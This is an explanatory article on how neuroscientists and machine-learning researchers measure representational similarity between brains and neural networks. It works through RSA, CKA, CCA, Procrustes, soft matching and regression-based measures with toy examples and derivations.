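# The dispute over how to measure representational similarity between neural networks, brains and AI systems

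## What does it mean for two systems to share a representation, and why is it hard to measure?

Representational similarity measures are statistical methods for comparing the internal activity of two systems, which may be a brain and an artificial neural network, two brains, or two AI models. Neuroscientists use them to judge how well a network accounts for part of the brain. Machine-learning researchers use them to find out whether separately trained models have learned to organise their inputs in the same way. In this literature, a representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside a system, such as the firing rates of a few hundred neurons while a monkey looks at a picture of a chair, or the numbers that one layer of a network computes from the same picture. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational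 alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

Nobody has settled what it means for two systems' representations to agree. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that documented well over 30 measures in use. Different measures can rank the same systems differently.

### Two tables with the same rows

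In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), for example, Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed two macaques 5,760 images of animals, boats, chairs, faces and other objects on unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest area of the pathway that supports object recognition. The team averaged the firing rate for each image at each site over a short window after the image appeared, which gave a table of 5,760 rows and 168 columns. They then ran the same images through a four-layer network with 1,250 outputs at the top, which gave a second table of 5,760 rows and 1,250 columns.

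Each table is a response matrix, with one row for each stimulus and one column for each unit. A unit may be a neuron, a network unit or a voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices, made from the same inputs, and returns a number. Comparing a network with a brain therefore means comparing two matrices with different numbers of columns.

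The two tables cannot be compared by correlating their columns one by one, because one has 168 columns and the other has 1,250. Trimming the network to 168 units would not help, because the order of the columns is arbitrary and electrode 12 has no known counterpart in unit 12 or in any other single unit. Neuroscientists call this the correspondence problem. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, describes it and points out that it also arises between two people, two species, or two ways of recording from the same brain. *Representational geometry* notes that estimating a unit-to-unit mapping is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

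Representations are hard to compare even between two networks of identical design with no recording noise. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on the same toy task from different random starting weights. The most active neurons in the two networks behaved quite differently, but the leading weighted combinations of neurons traced almost identical curves, up to a flip of sign. Whether the two networks "learned the same representation" therefore depends on whether one compares individual neurons or combinations of them. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already tried matching neurons one to one, then one to several, then group to group.

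Noise makes the brain's table harder to use. A network normally returns the same numbers every time it processes an image, whereas a neuron's response varies from one presentation to the next. Experimenters average over repeats, but some variation remains that no model could predict from the image. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model can reach given this variation. To estimate it, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* splits the repeated presentations into two halves, checks how consistent each site's responses are between them, and corrects for each half containing only half the data. If noise accounts for 40 per cent of a neuron's variance across images, a perfect model could explain 60 per cent, and a model that explains 30 per cent has captured half of the explainable variance. Variation between individuals can also set a ceiling when the target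 is a typical brain rather than one particular animal's.

Yamins and colleagues report their main result on this adjusted scale. They fitted a weighted sum of the network's outputs to each neural site's responses to some of the images, then used it to predict the site's responses to the rest. The predictions explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median site. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* reports a similar figure, 51.6 per cent, for predictions of V1, an early visual area, from a network's best layer.

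Yamins and colleagues also made a second comparison, with a very different result. They took the fitted model's predicted responses for the whole neural population, computed the distance between each pair of objects, and compared this table of distances with the one from the real neurons. The match came close to the noise ceiling. They infer that much of the variance they could not explain at single sites may not matter for object recognition. They may be right, but the close match cannot show this by itself, because a table of distances does not record what any single site did. Two populations can have matching tables even if many of their sites differ.

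### What a measure throws away

Because nobody knows which units in one system correspond to which units in the other, every measure has to ignore some differences between the two tables. An invariance is a change to a representation that a measure is designed to ignore, so the score stays the same. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of invariance that researchers have used. Most of the dispute is about rotation, uniform rescaling and general linear mixing.

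Suppose a system has only two units, and a picture of a dog produces the responses 9 and 1, a cat 9 and 3, and a truck 1 and 2. If we plot these responses as points on a plane, the dog and the cat are close together and the truck is far from both. The table below gives the distances between the pictures before and after three changes.

| Pair | Original | Rotated by 45° | All responses × 10 | Unit 1 ÷ 8, unit 2 × 4 |
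|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 8.0 |
| dog and truck | 8.1 | 8.1 | 81 | 4.1 |
| cat and truck | 8.1 | 8.1 | 81 | 4.1 |

Rotating the cloud of points preserves every distance between them, but makes each new unit a mix of the two old ones. A measure that is invariant to rotation therefore can't show that one particular neuron distinguished trucks from animals. (Such measures are normally also invariant to reflections and to reordering the columns.) This is a loss if the axes mean something. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", where a rotation would destroy what makes the axis useful.

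Rescaling multiplies every response by the same factor. It discards the overall strength of the activity and keeps the ratios between distances. Few people object to this, because spikes per second and network activations have no common unit.

General linear mixing is far more permissive, because it allows any reversible linear recombination of the units, including stretching along one direction and squeezing along another, as in the last column of the table. The dog and the cat started as the closest pair and are now the farthest apart, but reversing the arithmetic would still recover the original responses. A measure that is invariant to linear mixing must therefore score the first and last columns as the same representation. It ignores the relative distances between items and keeps only the information that a weighted sum of the units could recover.

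A principal component is a direction in a system's activity space, and components are ranked by how much of the variance across stimuli they explain. In the toy system, the first component runs along unit 1 and explains about 96 per cent of the variance, while the second runs along unit 2 and explains the rest. After the stretch in the last column, the direction of unit 2 explains 98 per cent. So linear mixing, unlike rotation and uniform rescaling, also does not preserve the relative sizes of the principal components.

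Raghu and colleagues favoured a measure that ignores the size of a representation's components. A good argument for this is that the next layer multiplies its inputs by weights, so a suitable change to those weights can cancel any reversible linear mixing in the layer below and leave the network's output the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that training is sensitive to scale even if the finished network need not be. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components. A measure that is invariant to linear mixing gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

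They also proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, any such measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank (one in which no row is a weighted sum of the others). With 100 images and 100 units, for example, mixing can turn any full-rank table into any other. This problem affects a wide convolutional layer tested on a few hundred images, but not the tables from the macaque experiment, which have 5,760 rows.

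Both arguments are about artificial networks, where researchers can inspect the weights and the training procedure. They are less certain how later cells in a brain use the activity of earlier ones. Yamins and colleagues assume that later cells take weighted sums and then apply simple nonlinear steps, and the case for ignoring linear mixing in the brain relies on some assumption of that sort.

Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate the central difficulty with two imagined systems that two measures would score in opposite ways, even with both calculated correctly. One system devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and the other does the reverse. A regression from one to the other would score them as identical, because each contains everything needed to reconstruct the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables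 of distances between stimuli, would score them as very dissimilar, because A dominates the distances in one and B in the other.

### What researchers do with the scores

Much of the work ranks models by how well they account for the brain. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 models with IT cortex in humans and monkeys, and found that models better at categorising objects resembled IT more. Yamins and colleagues scored thousands of candidate networks using another method and found the same tendency. Among networks tuned for object categorisation, the correlation between performance and success at predicting IT was 0.78. Public benchmarks such as Brain-Score have since published such rankings as leaderboards. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, observe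 that researchers use such comparisons to decide which architectures are worth pursuing and which theories of a cognitive function remain viable.

Other studies compare layers or training methods. Raghu and colleagues tracked each layer of a network through training and found that the layers nearest the input settled first. They proposed freezing those layers early to save computation. Kornblith and colleagues reported that early layers learn similar representations from different datasets, while later layers do not.

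The most ambitious use of similarity measures is to argue that AI systems are learning the same features of the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations increasingly converge as models grow, across architectures and even between vision and language. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the evidence as a rise in several similarity measures. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a rise in one score does not establish convergence in every respect, because each measure preserves some relations among stimuli and drops others.

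A researcher who wants to rank models needs only a score that puts them in the right order, but one who claims that two systems share a representation needs the number itself to mean something. The blog post *How can a neural network be like the brain?* asks what a similarity of 0.5 between a brain and a network would mean. The extremes are easy to interpret, because a system matches itself and does not match random noise, but nearly every published result falls in between.

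Representational alignment differs from AI alignment in the more familiar sense, which *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes as bringing the performance of AI systems into line with goals. Muttenthaler and colleagues call the effort to match human values "value alignment" and distinguish it from representational alignment, which they regard as neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to produce matching outputs. A network could closely resemble human visual cortex and still serve ends that nobody wants. The term is not used consistently, however. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) applies "representational alignment" to safety methods that examine or alter a model's internal activity rather than its behaviour, and these methods need not involve a second system.

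### How the dispute arose

Psychologists were comparing systems by their patterns of similarity by 1970, but the present methods date from 2008, when Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models without matching individual units. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues used regression to predict responses in monkey visual cortex from a deep network, and Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached a similar conclusion with RSA. Machine-learning researchers then began comparing networks with one another. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues adapted canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the pairs of directions in two systems that correlate most, and Morcos and colleagues developed a variant in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018). Kornblith and colleagues responded in 2019 with centered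 kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products between stimuli within each system and is invariant to rotation and rescaling but not to general linear mixing. Several critiques followed in 2024. Murphy and colleagues proposed a correction for bias in CKA scores. Soni and colleagues, in a preprint cited by *Contravariance Theory* (2026), argued that conclusions about networks and brains depend strongly on the chosen measure. According to *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), Dujmović and colleagues found that measures such as RSA are not robust to perturbations of the input.

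Researchers now disagree about more than which formula to use. Kornblith and colleagues reason from invariance, narrowing the set of acceptable measures by deciding which differences between representations should count. Williams and the Muttenthaler group doubt that one measure could serve every purpose and want researchers to report several, because a high regression score means something different from a high geometric score. Bowers and colleagues object that a network can score well against the brain while relying on different features. Khaous and Wisniewski think the debate over measures has overlooked an earlier decision about which stimuli to compare and how to group them. They also suggest that the choice of measure is still open after a decade because there is no outside standard for a good similarity score. Without one, they say, researchers can only check a measure against other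 measures, against its own stability, or against disturbances whose importance someone has to argue for.

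## How do RSA and CKA compare two systems, and are they the same measure?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) both avoid the correspondence problem by comparing the stimuli with one another within each system, and then comparing the two sets of results. *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

### RSA step by step

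RSA starts from the response matrix. The analyst calculates the distance between two rows, such as those for the dog and the cat, and repeats this for every pair of stimuli. The results form the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with a row and a column for each stimulus. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed the RDM in *Representational similarity analysis* as a common format for very different kinds of data. The format works because the size of an RDM depends only on the number of stimuli. With 5,760 images, it has 5,760 rows and columns, whether the responses came from 168 electrodes or 1,250 network units.

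Each distance appears twice in the table, once above the diagonal and once below, so the analyst keeps only the upper triangle and writes it out as a list. Three images give a list of 3 distances, and 5,760 images give about 16.6 million. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) tells students in its course slides to always leave out the diagonal. The diagonal is all zeros in every system, so including it would inflate the score.

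The last step is to correlate one system's list with the other's. *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, a Stanford lecture (Kazemian, 2025), gives a well-known example from 2008. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared human IT cortex, measured with brain scans, to monkey IT cortex, measured with electrodes, and found a correlation of 0.49.

Analysts must choose how to measure the distance between two stimuli. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two response patterns. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the patterns, so it ignores how strongly each stimulus drives the neurons overall. Correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between the patterns, and it also ignores each pattern's average level. If one picture produces the responses 2, 4 and 6 in three neurons and another produces 4, 8 and 12, their Euclidean distance is about 7.5, but their cosine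 and correlation distances are both zero.

Researchers also have to choose how to compare the two lists. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) base this choice on what a model is supposed to predict. If it predicts only the order of the distances from smallest to largest, they recommend Spearman's rank correlation, or a version of Kendall's if any model predicts ties. If it predicts the relative sizes of the gaps between distances, Pearson correlation is suitable. Cosine similarity is stricter, because it also treats zero distance as meaningful. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used Pearson correlation to build the RDMs and Spearman correlation to compare them, according to Klabunde and colleagues.

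Noise in brain recordings makes these choices matter more. It pushes two measured patterns apart even if the true patterns are identical, so the estimated distances come out too large. When the noise is equal and independent across stimuli, it adds the same amount on average to every squared distance, which doesn't affect the correlation between RDMs. Otherwise, the noise can look like structure. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated recordings of four conditions that contained only noise, with a slight correlation (0.15) between neighbouring conditions, as can happen when a scanner session presents them in a fixed order. Comparing RDMs by correlation assigned 76.8 per cent of these datasets to one of two candidate models, where an unbiased method would have split them evenly. The split was even when the team estimated each distance by multiplying pattern differences from separate repeats,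 so that no measurement's noise was multiplied by itself.

### Linear CKA

CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues proposed it, starts from the same two response matrices, X and Y. The analyst first centers each column by subtracting the unit's average response across all the stimuli. Then, for each pair of stimuli, the analyst multiplies their responses unit by unit and adds up the products. This sum, the inner product, is large when the two stimuli push the same units in the same direction from their averages. The inner products for all pairs form the Gram matrix, written XXᵀ for the first system and YYᵀ for the second.

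Linear CKA is the normalized inner product of the two Gram matrices:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. The bars in the denominator stand for the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we write each Gram matrix as one long list, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only when the Gram matrices are identical up to scale.

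Kornblith and colleagues show that a second formula gives the same number:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here YᵀX has one entry for each pair of units, one from each system, which measures how strongly the two vary together across the stimuli. (Dividing YᵀX by the number of stimuli minus one gives the cross-covariance matrix.) So agreement about pairs of stimuli can also be read as covariation between pairs of units, summed over all the pairs without matching units one to one. The second formula often takes less computation. For the 5,760 images and the macaque recordings, each Gram matrix would have 33 million entries, while YᵀX would have 210,000.

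Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA equals two older measures, Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951 and the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976. The name CKA comes from kernel methods in machine learning, where a kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. Linear CKA uses the inner product as its kernel. A common nonlinear choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is close to 1 for neighbouring stimuli and falls towards 0 for distant ones, and a width parameter sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default.

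### Deriving the link

Distances and inner products describe the same arrangement of points. If gᵢⱼ is the inner product of stimuli i and j, the squared Euclidean distance between them is

dᵢⱼ² = gᵢᵢ + gⱼⱼ − 2gᵢⱼ

Double-centering the table of squared distances means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. The term gᵢᵢ is constant along row i, and gⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so both cancel. This leaves minus two times the centered Gram matrix.

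The toy system's responses to the dog (9, 1), the cat (9, 3) and the truck (1, 2) illustrate this. The squared distance between the dog and the cat is 4. In the table of squared distances, the dog's row and the cat's column both average 23, and the whole table averages 29.8, so the double-centered entry is 4 − 23 − 23 + 29.8, or −12.2. After each column of responses is centered, the dog's responses are (2.67, −1) and the cat's are (2.67, 1). Their inner product is 6.1, which multiplied by −2 gives the same −12.2.

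The factor of minus two appears in both systems' matrices, so it cancels in the cosine. RSA therefore gives exactly the same score as linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, double-centers both RDMs and compares them by cosine.

Williams (2024) set out this result in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, describing RSA and CKA as "largely equivalent" once RSA includes the centering step. A shorter version, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), extends the result to nonlinear kernels. Any kernel defines a distance through the formula above, and centering that distance recovers the kernel. The RBF kernel, for example, corresponds to a distance that rises and then levels off, so CKA with this kernel closely resembles topological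 RSA, a 2024 variant that flattens large distances.

Kornblith and colleagues had already published an identity that relates canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to both RSA and CKA. Rescaling each system so that all its principal components have equal variance makes linear CKA equal to the mean squared canonical correlation, apart from a factor that depends on the numbers of units. Without this rescaling, linear CKA gives more weight to the components with more variance.

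Williams suggests that researchers overlooked the link between RSA and CKA because separate communities used the two measures and rarely cited each other. This fairly describes practice, but much of the result was already in print. Diedrichsen and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, proved a nearly identical result in 2020. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), which Williams wrote with Kornblith and others, describes RSA and linear CKA as closely related ways to compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ.

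The distances in an RDM are not independent, because the dog–cat and dog–truck distances both rely on the same measurement of the dog. Even under the simplest noise, the errors in two such distances have a correlation of 0.25. Diedrichsen and colleagues corrected for this by "whitening" the distances, which gives less weight to the combinations of distances that noise disturbs most, and then taking the cosine between the two systems' whitened distances. If the noise is independent and equal across stimuli, and the distances are the ordinary squared ones, the result is linear CKA. This gives a reason to prefer the CKA form, which Williams's algebra alone does not. In simulations based on three brain-imaging experiments, whitening substantially improved the chance of picking the correct model.

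The equivalence also lets researchers apply results about one method to the other. Williams notes that existing bounds on how many stimuli CKA needs hold directly for centered RSA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses the equivalence to extend its analysis of CKA to centered RSA.

### Why published scores still differ

Most published RSA scores come from versions of RSA that do not equal CKA. The table below compares the toy system with a stretched copy, in which unit 1 is divided by 8 and unit 2 is multiplied by 4. Using only three stimuli exaggerates the spread in scores, but the arithmetic is the same in a real study.

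| Distance | How the two systems' tables are compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | Pearson or Spearman correlation | −1.00 |
| Euclidean | Cosine | 0.72 |
| Squared Euclidean | Cosine | 0.39 |
| Squared Euclidean, double-centered | Cosine | 0.07 |
| None (linear CKA) | Cosine of the centered Gram matrices | 0.07 |

A single pair of systems can thus look opposite, fairly similar or almost unrelated. (Kazemian lists it as a drawback of both RSA and CKA that two systems related by a linear transformation, as these are, can look different.)

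Part of the spread comes from leaving out the centering. Distances are never negative, so the cosine between two uncentered RDMs is always above zero. Williams shows that with three stimuli and two units, the cosine of the squared distances cannot fall below one third. Suppose one system gives the dog and the cat identical responses and sets the truck apart, while the other puts the truck halfway between the dog and the cat. Linear CKA is then 0, but the uncentered cosine is one third. Williams considers this inflation arguably undesirable, though the 2025 paper leaves open whether RSA should always include centering.

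Pearson correlation also subtracts a mean, but it subtracts one average from the whole list of distances, which removes any constant that the distances share. Double-centering keeps that constant, so CKA is higher when both systems merely represent all the stimuli as distinct. A system that placed the dog, the cat and the truck at equal distances from one another would score 0.74 against the original toy system on linear CKA, but the Pearson correlation between their RDMs would be undefined because one list has no variation. Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that their whitened cosine is often close to 1 for most models for this reason, and they suggest comparing every model with a null model in which all distances are equal. A CKA of 0.7 and an RDM correlation of 0.3 may therefore describe the same pair of systems, so the two numbers cannot be compared directly. Small samples can raise CKA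 further.

Rank correlation also breaks the equivalence between RSA and CKA. A Spearman score stays the same if one system's large distances double without changing order, whereas CKA responds to the sizes of the distances. Williams excludes rank-based RSA from the proof because it is hard to analyse mathematically. NIMH's slides give rank correlation as the default for comparing RDMs, so the proof leaves out a large part of ordinary practice.

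Linear CKA and Euclidean RSA are invariant to rotation, but RSA with correlation distance is not, because a pattern's average across units depends on which axes the units define. In the toy system, the correlation distance between the dog and the truck is 2, the largest possible value. Rotating the responses by 45 degrees preserves every Euclidean distance but reduces this correlation distance to 0. The change is this extreme because a correlation across only two units must be 1, −1 or undefined, but correlation distance also depends on the axes in larger systems. Two groups that both report "RSA" may therefore be using measures that differ in whether rotating a representation changes the result.

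These differences do not always change a study's conclusions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared regions of people's brains with one another and with layers of AI models, using images of natural scenes. It built the RDMs from correlation distance and compared them by Pearson correlation. Switching to Spearman correlation gave a nearly identical map of which regions agreed across people, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of regional scores. Switching to CKA, a larger change, again showed hubs in early visual, ventral and lateral occipitotemporal cortex. The finding about where people's brains agree most therefore appears to hold across these measures, although agreement on a map is a weaker test than agreement on the scores.

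### Keeping only the neighbours

RSA and CKA both use the relations between all pairs of stimuli, including pairs that are far apart. Mutual nearest neighbours, the main measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), uses only information about which stimuli are close. For each stimulus, it lists the k closest stimuli in each system, judged by inner product, and divides the number that appear in both lists by k. The score is the average of this fraction over all the stimuli. If k is 10 and the two lists share three stimuli on average, the score is 0.3.

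The two systems can receive different inputs, as long as the inputs come in pairs. Huh and colleagues give a vision model images from Wikipedia and a language model the captions. They then check whether the images closest to a given image in the vision model have the captions closest to its caption in the language model.

The mutual-nearest-neighbour score discards far more information than the other two measures. Suppose a network moves all its animal pictures further from all its vehicle pictures without changing the arrangement within each group. If every picture's nearest neighbours were already in its own group, the score stays the same, although linear CKA and Pearson-based RSA scores would normally change. The score also ignores the order of the neighbours within each list. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a variant called Rank Similarity that accounts for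 the order of the shared neighbours. A high mutual-nearest-neighbour score is therefore evidence that two systems agree about local groupings, but not that they arrange those groups in the same way.

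## How do measures that fit a mapping between two systems work?

Fitted measures link units in one system to units in the other, unlike RSA, CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. The analyst chooses a family of permitted mappings, finds the one that brings the first response matrix closest to the second, and scores how well the two then match. A wider family can remove more of the differences between the systems. For two systems of 100 units each, a one-to-one pairing can only reorder the units, while a rotation has 4,950 adjustable angles and an unrestricted linear map has 10,000 weights.

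Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, rank three of these measures from strictest to most flexible: soft matching, Procrustes and linear predictivity. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is even more flexible because it fits a linear transformation to each system.

### Soft matching

When two systems have the same number of units, the analyst can pair each unit in one with a single unit in the other. Even 100 units allow too many pairings to check one by one, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly. One-to-one pairing fails when the systems differ in size. Khosla and Williams (2023) solved this in *Soft Matching Distance* by using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost.

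Each of the Nx units in the first system is like a warehouse holding 1/Nx of the goods, and each of the Ny units in the second needs 1/Ny of them. Moving goods from unit i to unit j costs more the more their responses differ. The transport matrix P lists how much goes from each unit to each other unit, under three constraints:

Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0, each row of P sums to 1/Nx, each column of P sums to 1/Ny

The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest possible cost:

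d(X, Y) = √( min over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

Here xᵢ is the column of unit i's responses to all the stimuli. If the two systems have the same number of units, the optimal plan is normally a one-to-one pairing. In the macaque experiment, each electrode would be matched to the equivalent of about 7.4 network units. Khosla and Williams also define a correlation score, which rescales every unit to the same strength and averages the correlations between matched units.

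The constraints stop a wide layer from resembling everything. Suppose X has three units, Y has three units uncorrelated with those of X, and Z contains copies of all six. If every unit could take its best partner, Z would score 1 with both X and Y, even though X and Y would score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 with each, because each has counterparts for only half of Z's units. Kazemian notes the drawback that every model unit has to be matched to one or more neurons. A network unit can therefore lower the score just because the electrodes missed the neuron that resembles it.

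Soft matching is useful only if individual units are meaningful. Khosla and Williams tested this on pairs of trained image networks by gradually rotating one network's responses towards a random orientation. The soft matching score fell steadily, even when the networks differed in architecture or training images, whereas rotation should have made no systematic difference if the axes were arbitrary. A likely reason is that common nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, act on each unit separately and so favour some axes over others. This weakens the argument that the next layer could undo any mixing. The experiment shows that tuning agrees across networks more than chance would predict, but it doesn't show that networks learn the same units.

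### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance allows a rotation or reflection of the whole cloud of points. The analyst first centers each column and divides each matrix by its overall size, which removes differences in average response and total strength. The distance is then

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖, where QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q restricts it to rotations and reflections. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ), where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries, and only this last term depends on Q. Kornblith and colleagues give the standard solution. Singular value decomposition writes YᵀX as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ stretches along perpendicular axes. The best Q is UVᵀ, which keeps U and V and leaves out the stretch. Since both matrices now have size 1, the result is

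d² = 2 − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σ's are the singular values, the amounts of stretching in Σ. This version also works when the systems have different numbers of units. The older approach pads the smaller table with columns of zeros.

Linear CKA uses the same singular values but squares them before adding them up, so the largest shared components count for more. If there are two singular values and one is ten times the other, the smaller contributes one eleventh of the Procrustes sum and about one hundredth of the CKA sum.

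The toy system of dog, cat and truck shows how soft matching and Procrustes differ. The copy rotated by 45 degrees has a Procrustes distance of 0 from the original, but a soft matching correlation of only 0.59, because each of its units mixes two old ones. The stretched copy rescales each unit separately, so each unit keeps its tuning but the cloud of points changes shape. Its soft matching correlation is therefore 1, while its Procrustes distance is 1.14 out of a maximum of 1.41.

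Published Procrustes scores use several scales. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses the squared distance, which would be 1.30 for the stretched copy. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) reports one minus the distance, which would be −0.14. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also covers a cosine form, normalized Bures similarity, which would be 0.35.

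### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity predicts each unit in a target system from a weighted sum of all the units in another. If X holds the predictor's responses and Y the target's, ridge regression chooses the table of weights B that minimizes

‖Y − XB‖² + α‖B‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. Without the penalty, a regression on hundreds of overlapping units can fit the data closely by giving the units huge weights of opposite sign, which mostly reproduces noise. The penalty shrinks the weights most along the predictor's small principal components. In the toy system, the squared responses sum to 42.7 along the first component and 2 along the second. With α set to 2, the regression keeps 96 per cent of the unpenalized weight on the first component and 50 per cent on the second.

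The analyst scores the regression on stimuli that were not used to fit it, because a close fit to the stimuli used for fitting proves little. In five-fold cross-validation, which Wu and colleagues use, the analyst splits the stimuli into five groups, fits the weights on four, predicts the responses to the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over the target's units. Khosla and Williams instead split their images once. They fitted the weights on 70 per cent, used 10 per cent to choose among eight values of α, and scored the regression on the remaining 20 per cent.

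Measures that share a name can fit the mapping differently. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) sets the regression penalty, α, at 100 and limits each regression to the 500 inputs that correlate most with its target. Wu and colleagues use no penalty.

The score also depends on which system predicts which. Suppose system A has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and system B has a single unit that copies one of them. A predicts B perfectly, but B explains only half of A's variance. Bo and colleagues average the scores from the two directions. Studies of the brain often run the regression only from network to brain because, as Kazemian points out, researchers have access to every unit in the model but often to only a few in the brain. If the recordings fail to predict the network, the reason may just be that some neurons weren't recorded. Kazemian also doubts that symmetry is the right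 goal, since mappings between two brains are not symmetric either. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) keeps both directions but limits the mapping to the strictest kind that still works between real animals.

Regression treats the predictor's units differently from the target's. Without a penalty, any invertible linear mixing of the predictor's units leaves the predictions unchanged, because the weights can undo it. With a penalty, rotating the predictor still makes no difference, but stretching it does, since a unit divided by 8 needs a weight eight times larger, which is penalized more. Mixing the target's units can change the score with or without a penalty. Khosla and Williams describe linear predictivity as invariant to all invertible linear maps, but this is true only for the predictor and only without a penalty, and they used one.

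### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA fits weights to both systems. It finds the weighted sum of units in X and the weighted sum of units in Y that correlate most strongly across the stimuli. It then finds the next best pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own system, and continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller system has dimensions. The score is the average of the pairs' correlations, called canonical correlations, or of their squares.

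*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* relates canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to Procrustes. Whitening rescales each system so that all its principal components have equal variance. After whitening and the best rotation, the cosine of the remaining angle between the two systems is the average canonical correlation. CCA is therefore a Procrustes comparison that ignores how much variance each component has, and partial whitening gives a continuous range of measures between Procrustes and CCA.

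Averaging treats a direction that carries almost no activity as equal to one that carries most of it. Two variants address this:

- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues, first drops each system's smallest components, usually keeping enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations of what is left.
- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keeps every direction but weights its correlation by how much of one system's original activity it accounts for.

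PWCCA is asymmetric because its weights come from only one of the systems. It is also close to regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that if you square both the correlations and the terms that make up the weights, you get exactly the share of variance that an unpenalized regression explains.

A version of CCA with a ridge penalty on each system connects CCA, regression and CKA. With no penalties, it is ordinary CCA. As the penalty on one system grows very large while the other stays at zero, the suitably normalized score approaches the regression score. When both penalties grow very large, it approaches linear CKA. The three measures therefore differ mainly in how much they favour large components. CCA does so for neither system, regression for one and linear CKA for both.

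### Why ignoring all linear mixing can fail

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about layers with at least as many units as stimuli has a short proof. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units processes 50 images. Its response matrix X has 50 rows and 1,000 columns, and normally no row is a weighted sum of the others. Let Y be a matrix of the same size filled with random numbers.

Add 950 rows to each table, chosen so that all 1,000 rows are independent. This gives two square matrices, X′ and Y′, that have inverses. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ also has an inverse, and X′A = Y′. The top 50 rows of that equation read

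XA = Y

A reversible linear mixing can turn the layer's responses, X, into a table of random numbers, Y. A measure that ignores such mixing must give X and Y the same score against any third system, so Y matches X as well as X matches itself. In CCA, centering the columns leaves 49 dimensions among the 50 images, and all 49 canonical correlations between X and Y equal 1.

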